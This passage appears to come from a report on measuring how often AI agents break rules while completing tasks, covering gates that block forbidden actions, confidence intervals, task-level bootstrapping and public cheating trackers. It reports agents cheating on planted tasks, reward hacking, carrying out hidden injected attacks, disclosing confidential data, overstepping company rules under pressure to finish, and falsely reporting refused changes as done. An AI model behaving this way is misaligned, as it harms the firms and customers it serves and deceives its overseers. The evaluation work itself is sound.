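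On $\tau^2$-bench, the models that completed more tasks had fewer flagged runs (correlation −0.82). On DTap, the models that completed more ordinary tasks also carried out more of the hidden attacks (+0.94). Both correlations come from only five models, but both have plausible explanations. Many violations on $\tau^2$-bench leave the database in the wrong state, so the agent also fails the task. On DTap, an attack succeeds only if the agent is able to carry out the attacker's instructions, and the smallest model may lack the skill.

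### Why comparing agents differs from changing one agent

*Unfinished-Bench* produces opposite patterns depending on whether we compare models with each other or compare the same model under different instructions. In the control tasks, the action that would otherwise be forbidden is allowed, so the share of runs in which a model takes it shows how often the model gets that part of the work done. The first column below gives that share, and the second gives the violation rate for document rules, both without persistence:

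| Model | Took the action when it was allowed | Took it when a document forbade it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 94.3% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.8% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.8% | 5.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 79.4% | 64.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 63.9% | 59.8% |

Among the twelve models, those that took the allowed action more often tended to have lower violation rates, though the correlation (−0.51) was not statistically significant. Yet telling models to finish more (the persistence instruction) raised the violation rate for document rules in eleven of the twelve.

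These results are compatible because switching to a different model is not the same change as pressuring a model to finish. Models differ in their training, which affects both how well they work and how readily they follow rules. A developer can improve both at once, so a more capable model may also be more careful. Pressure to finish pushes a model with the same training to do more to complete each task, including breaking a rule that is in the way.

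A firm should therefore use the comparison that matches its decision. If it is replacing one assistant with another, it should compare agents. If it is thinking of adding "don't stop until it's done" to its current assistant's instructions, it should test that assistant with and without the sentence, because it can't infer the sentence's effect from a low violation rate among capable agents in general.

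### Completion when a gate blocks forbidden calls

A gate changes what an agent can do without changing the agent's training. *NOMOS* reports results with and without a gate on the airline and retail tasks of $\tau^2$-bench, which are compatible tasks. In this table, a "change" is a tool call that altered or tried to alter the company's records, excluding calls that the gate stopped.

| Tasks and model | Completion rate | Safe completion rate | Changes per run | Violations per run |
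|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Gemma 4 26B | 39.2% → 47.6% | 32.4% → 47.6% | 1.41 → 0.46 | 0.94 → 0.01 |
| Airline, Llama 3.3 70B | 22.8% → 46.8% | 18.4% → 46.8% | 1.65 → 0.11 | 1.44 → 0.01 |
| Retail, Gemma 4 26B | 52.4% → 50.2% | 41.0% → 47.8% | 1.34 → 1.28 | 0.41 → 0.09 |

On the airline tasks, Gemma's completion rate rose by 8.4 points with the gate, but the 95% interval of −1.2 to 18.0 includes zero. The rise in safe completion is clearer, at 15.2 points (7.2 to 24.0). Seventeen of Gemma's 98 successful runs without the gate contained a violation, compared with none of its 119 successful runs with it.

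Gemma also made only a third as many changes, yet it completed at least as many tasks. Llama's results suggest this was possible because the right result in many airline tasks is to leave the records alone, such as when the customer has no right to cancel. With the gate, Llama succeeded in 117 of 250 runs but made only 28 changes in total, so at least 89 of the successful runs involved no changes. The gate raised completion at least partly by stopping agents from making changes in tasks that needed none. The safe completion rate doesn't correct for this, because it also gives full credit to a run in which the agent changed nothing.

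In retail, the number of changes barely fell, so that comparison is better evidence of how a gate affects agents that still have work to do. The completion rate fell by 2.2 points, which could be due to chance (−7.9 to 3.5), and safe completion rose by 6.8 points (2.0 to 11.8). But the gain in safe completion almost disappears if one "yes" from a customer can cover several announced changes, because the safe completion rate without the gate is then 47.1% instead of 41.0%.

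*LEANGUARD* shows a small cost on the same benchmark. Its main comparison has lower completion rates than the 86.5% and 82.2% quoted earlier, but the fall is of a similar size. These figures average five Qwen models over the airline, retail and telecom tasks:

| Condition | Completion rate | Runs flagged for a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 72.7% | 9.7% |
| Gate that only refuses the call | 68.9% | 5.6% |
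| Gate that also explains the refusal | 70.9% | 6.5% |

The fall to 68.9% is statistically significant, but the fall to 70.9% is not. Results differed between models. The gate with explanations raised completion by 4.4 points for Qwen3.5-2B and lowered it by 6.5 points for Qwen3.8-27B. Agents found a permitted way to carry out only 5.5% of the actions refused without an explanation and 9.1% of those refused with one.

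Task completion can fall much more if the gate is too strict for the work. On DTap, the gate let agents read data but not change it, and completion of ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In DTap's telecom tasks, which rarely require changing data, completion stayed at about 75%.

A gate also helps less when the agent already follows the rules. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested another gate on the airline tasks in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*. It raised completion from 39% to 54% for a large Qwen model but changed nothing for a smaller one that rarely broke the policy. On a different benchmark, where the agent has to recognise from a conversation when an action is due, the gate's errors made the smaller model perform worse than it did without help.

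### Completion and violation as a plane

We can compare agents on both measures by plotting each one as a point, with completion rate on the horizontal axis and violations per run on the vertical axis. When tasks can be finished without breaking any rules, the best position is the bottom right corner, where an agent finishes every task and commits no violations.

In conflict tasks, no agent can reach that corner, because there are at least as many violations as completions. Every point therefore lies on or above the diagonal where the two are equal. An agent that follows every rule sits at the bottom left, as does an agent that does nothing. Control tasks such as those in *Unfinished-Bench* can distinguish these two agents. GLM 5.3 took the allowed action more often and the forbidden action less often than any of the other eleven models.

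If one agent is at least as good as another on both axes and better on one, a firm can choose it without deciding how bad a violation is. Otherwise, the firm needs a price per violation. Here are three invented assistants, with 100 runs each:

| Assistant | Completed runs | Violations | Violations per completed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 80 | 12 | 0.15 |
| G | 65 | 4 | 0.06 |
| H | 60 | 6 | 0.10 |

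G beats H on both axes, so H is never the best choice. F completes more runs than G but also commits more violations. If a completed run is worth $b$ and a violation costs $h$, an assistant with $C$ completions and $V$ violations is worth

$$bC - hV$$

F is worth more than G when the value of its 15 extra completions exceeds the cost of its 8 extra violations. The two are worth the same when

$$\frac{h}{b} = \frac{C_F - C_G}{V_F - V_G} = \frac{80 - 65}{12 - 4} = 1.875$$

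Suppose a completed run is worth $50 to the firm. F and G are then worth the same if each violation costs $93.75. If a violation costs $40, F is worth more, at $3,520 compared with $3,090 for G. If it costs $200, G is worth more, at $2,450 compared with $1,600 for F.

Violations per completed run can't replace this calculation. G has the lower ratio no matter how much weight each violation gets, but F is the better choice when that weight is small. Agents with the same ratio lie on a straight line through the bottom left corner of the plane, while agents with the same value lie on a line whose slope depends on the weight.

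The *LEANGUARD* results on $\tau^2$-bench are a real case in which no option wins on both axes. If we price each flagged run as one violation, the best option depends on the price as follows:

| Cost of a flagged run, in completed tasks | Best option |
|---|---|
| Less than about 0.56 | No gate |
| Between about 0.56 and 2.2 | Gate with explanations |
| More than about 2.2 | Gate that only refuses |

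The boundary at 2.2 is very uncertain because the two gates show no statistically significant difference in completion or in flagged runs.

As with severity weights, the office assistant's firm could set a different penalty for each kind of violation. If the firm decides that no amount of finished work makes up for altering a record under legal hold, it should first exclude any assistant that breaks that rule too often, then use the penalties to choose among the rest.

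## How far a difference between two agents can be trusted

The firm's choice between assistants F and G depends on counts from 100 runs each, and another 100 runs would give different counts. Suppose agent R breaks a rule in 12 of 100 runs, and agent S, working on other tasks, does so in 18 of 100. R's violation rate is 6 percentage points lower. If all the runs are independent, the standard error of that difference, which measures how much it would vary from test to test, is

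$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{100} + \frac{0.18 \times 0.82}{100}} \approx 0.050$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the observed difference, so it runs from about −4 to 16 points. S could be much worse than R or slightly better. At the same two rates, each agent would need about 270 runs for the interval to exclude zero.

This formula fails for an agent with no violations, because it gives a standard error of zero. We can instead look for the highest rate $p$ that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record. For 300 independent runs,

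$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx 1\%$$

For other numbers of runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. A firm that runs the agent 10,000 times a year could therefore see violations in about 100 of those runs, even after a test that found none.

### Why repeats add less than new tasks

Three runs of one task are not independent evidence, because the agent gets the same request, records and traps each time. If the office assistant notices the legal hold in one run, it will probably notice it in the others.

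Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, gave agents everyday errands and ran each task three times in every setting. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its runs. If repeats were independent and all tasks equally hard, its three attempts at a task would give mixed results about 70% of the time. They did so only 26% of the time. Statisticians express this likeness as a number $\rho$, which is 0 if repeats are no more alike than runs of different tasks and 1 if they always agree. Here it is

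$$\rho = 1 - \frac{26.3}{70.3} \approx 0.63$$

With $m$ repeats of each task, $N$ runs are worth about as much as

$$\frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The table applies this to an agent with no violations, assuming the same $\rho$, although violations may be more or less alike between repeats than passes are.

| Test | Runs | Worth in independent runs | Upper 95% bound on the violation rate |
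|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tasks, once each | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 100 tasks, three times each | 300 | 133 | 2.2% |
| 100 tasks, ten times each | 1,000 | 150 | 2.0% |
| 30 tasks, ten times each | 300 | 45 | 6.4% |

Increasing the number of repeats from three to ten requires 700 more runs and barely lowers the bound, so the money would be better spent on writing new tasks.

The study of performance targets by Li, Fung and colleagues gives an upper bound of 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, which fits this reasoning. The bound is based on 40 clean scenarios and uses a slightly stricter formula than the one above. Treating the 80 clean runs as independent would have given about 4.5%.

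### Resampling whole tasks

An evaluator can avoid estimating $\rho$ by using a *bootstrap*, which imitates new tests by drawing from the results of the old one:

1. Group the results by task, keeping all the repeats of a task together.
2. Draw tasks at random until there are as many as in the original test. The same task may come up more than once.
3. Calculate the rate from the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

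For violations per objective, step 3 has to recalculate both totals, because a different set of tasks changes the number of completed objectives as well as the number of violations. Here is a very small example, with the repeats of each task already added up:

| Task | Violations | Objectives completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15 |
| 2 | 1 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 8 | 40 |

The ratio is 8 violations to 40 objectives, or 0.20. If the draw is tasks 1, 3, 3 and 4, there are 13 violations and 31 objectives, and the ratio is 0.42. If it is tasks 1, 2, 2 and 4, the ratio is 3/49, or 0.06. Someone who kept the divisor at 40 would get 0.33 and 0.08, a narrower range, and so would underestimate the uncertainty. The error is largest when the agent breaks the most rules on the tasks where it completes the fewest objectives, as in task 3.

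The method needs a reasonable number of tasks. For example, the three conflict tasks that Lee and colleagues used allow only ten different draws, no matter how many times each task is run.

Resampling whole tasks shows whether a result would hold for other tasks of the same kind. A firm whose assistant does the same cleanup every night may only care whether the result would hold for that cleanup, in which case the firm can keep the task fixed and resample the runs.

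### Comparing agents on the same tasks

Giving both agents the same tasks rules out a difference in difficulty, and often narrows the interval too. Suppose R and S now attempt the same 100 tasks once each, again with 12 and 18 violating runs. If only R breaks a rule on $r$ of the $n$ tasks and only S on $s$ of them, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{r + s - \frac{(s-r)^2}{n}}$$

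| Both break a rule | Only R does | Only S does | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tasks | 10 tasks | 16 tasks | −4 to 16 points |
| 8 tasks | 4 tasks | 10 tasks | −1 to 13 points |
| 12 tasks | 0 tasks | 6 tasks | 1 to 11 points |

Tasks on which both agents break a rule don't affect the difference, so the interval narrows as the overlap grows. The first row has about as much overlap as chance would produce, and its interval is the same as if the agents had been given separate sets of tasks. A reader who has only the two rates can't tell which row applies. *Unfinished-Bench* used the same kind of pairing to compare each model with and without persistence.

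When each task is run several times, the evaluator can resample whole tasks, keeping both agents' results for each task together. Koc and colleagues did this for safety failures. Gemini 4 Carbon failed a safety criterion in 20.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 9.4%, and the interval for the difference is 6.4 to 16.1 points, or nearly 5 points to each side. Each model had 4,500 runs on 100 tasks. If all the runs had been independent, the interval would have extended only about 1.5 points to each side, so for this comparison each model's 4,500 runs gave about as much precision as 400 independent ones.

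### Nineteen models on Era by Eon

The 40% violation rate that Sadon and colleagues reported comes from 41 office tasks on Era by Eon, a product that simulates a company and its business software. Each task has something that could lead the agent astray. In one, a customer's comment on a support ticket claims that the company has approved a 20% credit, but staff have refused it. Each of the 19 models attempted every task three times, for 2,337 runs. A gate blocked every change to the company's records, and attempted changes were counted as if they had gone through. Code flagged possible violations, and a person read every flagged run.

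Each answered run falls into one of three groups. It is *violated* if it contains at least one violation, *correct* if it has none and meets the goal, and *clean but not correct* if it has none but misses the goal. Across all models, 918 runs were violated, 1,089 were correct and 297 were clean but not correct. These are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | Tier | Violated | Correct | Clean but not correct | Unanswered | Violation rate (95% interval) |
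|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 26 | 81 | 13 | 3 | 22% (15 to 29%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 27 | 88 | 8 | 0 | 22% (15 to 29%) |
| Nova Pro | 1 | 28 | 30 | 64 | 1 | 23% (16 to 30%) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 29 | 78 | 16 | 0 | 24% (16 to 32%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 36 | 81 | 6 | 0 | 29% (21 to 37%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 | 45 | 69 | 3 | 6 | 38% (30 to 47%) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 3 | 50 | 57 | 16 | 0 | 41% (32 to 50%) |
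| Kimi K3 | 4 | 67 | 45 | 10 | 1 | 55% (46 to 64%) |

The three groups separate models that have similar violation rates. For example, Nova Pro and GPT-6 Astra have about the same violation rate, but Nova Pro completed only about a third as many runs correctly.

A *tier* groups models whose violation rates are too close for the test to distinguish. Tier boundaries need careful reading because models on either side can have almost identical rates. DeepSeek V3.2 is in tier 3 with 62 violated runs out of 123, and GPT-5.6 Sol is in tier 4 with 63. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 are in the same tier despite being 9 points apart.

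GPT-6.1 Sol narrowly misses the first tier. Sadon and colleagues compared models on the same tasks and found its violation rate higher than GPT-6 Astra's by slightly more than chance would explain, but a different random draw in the bootstrap can move it into tier 1. If the comparison were not paired by task, the interval for the difference would run from about −4 to 18 points, which includes zero. The net gap of nine violated runs also comes entirely from one of the benchmark's seven categories, in which agents handle confidential fields and misleading documents. GPT-6.1 Sol had 21 violated runs there and GPT-6 Astra had 12, while each had 15 on the other 29 tasks.

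The published intervals may be too narrow. Sadon and colleagues used a bootstrap but don't say whether they resampled runs or whole tasks, and the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is about as wide as 120 independent runs would give. If all three runs of a task always ended the same way, the interval would be about 9 to 34%. The correct width is probably between these two, because runs of the same task often did end the same way. In a task with a confidential risk score, twelve models disclosed the score to a customer at least once, and seven of them did so every time.

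The choice of grading rules adds uncertainty that no statistical interval covers. Sadon and colleagues decided how to grade some borderline cases after seeing a first version of the results. In one such case, an agent reports a change before learning that the change failed. The rules they applied then reclassified 33 runs as violations and raised Claude Opus 5.5's rate from 17% to 22%.

### Runs left out of the divisor

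Thirty-three runs on Era by Eon produced no usable answer, because the model refused to start, used the wrong format, filled its context window or hit an error at the provider. Sadon and colleagues leave these runs out of the violation rate. They point out that this favours a model that refuses to start a hard task, and they publish the number of unanswered runs so that readers can correct for it.

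If $N$ is the number of runs launched, $X$ the number excluded and $B$ the number of included runs with a violation, then the published rate is $B/(N-X)$. Whatever happened in the excluded runs, the rate over all launched runs lies between

$$\frac{B}{N} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{B+X}{N}$$

| Model | Published | Excluded runs count as clean | Excluded runs count as violations |
|---|---|---|---|
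| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26/120 (21.7%) | 26/123 (21.1%) | 29/123 (23.6%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27/123 (22.0%) | 27/123 (22.0%) | 27/123 (22.0%) |
| Nova Pro | 28/122 (23.0%) | 28/123 (22.8%) | 29/123 (23.6%) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 29/123 (23.6%) | 29/123 (23.6%) | 29/123 (23.6%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45/117 (38.5%) | 45/123 (36.6%) | 51/123 (41.5%) |

Claude Opus 5.5 has the lowest published rate. If its three excluded runs counted as violations, it would fall behind GPT-6 Astra and tie with the other two models in its tier. Counting them that way would be harsh, because in each one the agent correctly refused to start a task in which the user asks it to purge records that the company must keep. Excluding a run can therefore hide good behaviour as well as bad, so the evaluator should give the reason for each exclusion.

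### Three public trackers

Public trackers list one percentage for each model, and readers tend to treat it as a property of the model. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker covers 17 benchmarks, including the reward hacking test described earlier. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured cheating by nine agents in ten kinds of work. ShellBench compares 12 models in five harnesses. The first column below follows iAfrica's report, which gives neither the number of runs nor the completion rate.

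| | Frontier Hazard Tracker (reward hacking) | CheatBench | ShellBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Exploiting a loophole to score well | A run with at least one attempt to cheat | A run that fails at least one safety criterion |
| Divided by | Not reported | Runs in each category (tasks for software engineering), then an average over categories | All runs, including those on tasks with no safety criteria |
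| Scenarios | 25 | 13 environments and two chat settings, in ten categories | 100 tasks |
| Runs | Not reported | About 10 to 40 per agent in most categories | 53,100 in total |
| Completion shown beside violations | Not reported | Not in the main results | Yes |

Gray Swan used only 25 scenarios, so a single scenario can account for a small difference between two models. If each scenario had been run once with a yes-or-no result, the lowest possible rate above zero would be 4%, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% must come from repeated runs or partial scores. Even then, if the scenarios have equal weight, one in which a model always cheats adds 4 points to its rate, which is more than the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 (4.1%). The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 (50.9%) is much more reliable, because it requires a difference in at least 12 scenarios.

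The same tracker has a separate measure for hidden malicious instructions, which counts a model as compromised if an attack succeeds within 15 attempts. Gemini 4 Argon scores 2.3%, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, those figures would correspond to about 0.2% and 7% per attack. The same models would score much lower on a tracker that tried one attack per case.

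**Averages over different kinds of work.** On CheatBench, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46% and GPT-6 Astra 47%, but they cheat on different kinds of work. In a drawing competition, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 90% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. In tedious arithmetic, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 43% and GPT-6 Astra in 100%. If we treat the ten categories as a sample of the kinds of work an agent might do, the 95% interval for the overall difference runs from about −32 to 29 points. The same calculation for Claude Opus 5.5 (11%) and Grok 4.7 (78%) gives an interval of 40 to 94 points, so we can trust that difference.

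One of the ten scores, for telling users what they want to hear, measures how far the model shifts its estimates rather than a share of runs. The mix of tasks also differs slightly between agents. One category combines photographs to locate and jigsaw pieces to count. Claude Opus 5.5 had 20 of each, but Muse Spark 1.3 had 20 photographs and 10 jigsaws. Muse Spark cheated on 75% of the photographs and 20% of the jigsaws, so it scored 57%. With the same mix as Claude Opus 5.5, it would have scored 47.5%.

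An agent's score can change with the prompt and the harness. Most CheatBench prompts rely on common sense instead of stating the rule, for example by telling the agent that an interviewer will assess its writing. When Phan and colleagues added "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work", GPT-6 Astra's overall score fell from 47.4% to 4.2%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 74.9% to 79.6%. Changing the harness raised Muse Spark 1.3's average, excluding the chat category, from 41.6% to 96.6%.

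Several of the tasks also resemble conflict tasks. The jigsaw checker rejects the true number of pieces, and the protein-design checker accepts only sequences that the researchers planted, so an honest agent can't pass either task. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes Claude Opus 5.5 as the most trustworthy model, with an "11% cheat probability". The figure is an average over situations that invite cheating, so it doesn't estimate how often the model would cheat in a firm's ordinary work. Phan and colleagues caution that a low score shows only that an agent passed up the opportunities they planted.

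**Violations by omission.** ShellBench publishes enough data to count all four outcomes of a run: 23,552 safe completions, 2,589 unsafe completions, 21,197 safe failures and 5,751 unsafe failures, with 11 runs unresolved. But an agent that does nothing can fail ShellBench's safety criteria, whereas in CLAWSBENCH it looks safe. In the ShellBench tasks chosen for public release, the safety criterion that agents failed most often requires a plan to keep a child's school pickup covered, and an answer that doesn't mention the pickup fails it.

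Gemini 4 Carbon left no files in about 13% of its runs in two of the harnesses. Excluding runs that left no files shrinks its gap to GPT-6 Astra from 11.1 points to 6.8, with an interval of 2.1 to 11.9. In a small sample, human graders upheld only 10 of 17 safety failures that the model judge had found.

### Why one model gets several different rates

These are the published rates for three models:

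| Model | Era by Eon | Frontier Hazard Tracker (reward hacking) | CheatBench | ShellBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22% | 4.1% | 11% | 16.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 22% | not reported | 47% | 9.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 46% | 50.9% | 78% | not tested |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are level on Era by Eon. Opus is far ahead on CheatBench, and GPT-6 Astra is ahead on ShellBench. These results are compatible because each test measures something different. A model may leave an answer key alone and still tell a customer that a refused change went through. Era by Eon counts that false report, but CheatBench has no task that tests for it. The tests also differ in how many chances they give an agent to break a rule. Every Era by Eon task has a feature meant to test the agent's conduct, while some ShellBench tasks have no safety criteria.

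A firm can therefore use a tracker to compare models within one column if the gap is wide enough, but it shouldn't compare numbers from different columns. The most relevant column for the firm's own office assistant is the one whose tasks and rules are closest to the firm's.

### The figures a reader needs

Six figures are enough to recalculate the main rates: runs launched, runs excluded, triggered events, violations of each rule, objectives completed and safe completions. Totals alone don't give the violation rate, so the evaluator should publish a row for every run and name the task, which also lets readers resample whole tasks. Here is an invented log for the office assistant, with five objectives in each task:

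| Run | Task | Excluded | Triggered events | Violations by rule | Objectives completed | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cleanup | no | 9 | none | 5 | yes |
| 2 | Cleanup | no | 8 | 2 unapproved deletions | 5 | no |
| 3 | Cleanup | yes (email service failed) | 3 | none | 1 | no |
| 4 | Invoices | no | 4 | none | 3 | no |
| 5 | Invoices | no | 6 | 1 payroll file opened, 1 customer list sent outside | 4 | no |
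| 6 | Invoices | no | 5 | none | 5 | yes |

Leaving out run 3, a reader can calculate:

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 2 of 5 runs | 40% |
| Violations per run | 4/5 | 0.8 |
| Violations per triggered event | 4/32 | 12.5% |
| Violations per objective | 4/22 | 0.18 |
| Completion rate | 3 of 5 runs | 60% |
| Safe completion rate | 2 of 5 runs | 40% |
| Unsafe share of completions | 1 of 3 completed runs | 33% |

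If run 3 were included, the violation rate would be 33% if that run counts as clean and 50% if it counts as a violation. Calculating violations per tool call requires another column for the number of calls, and severity scores require one for how serious each violation was.
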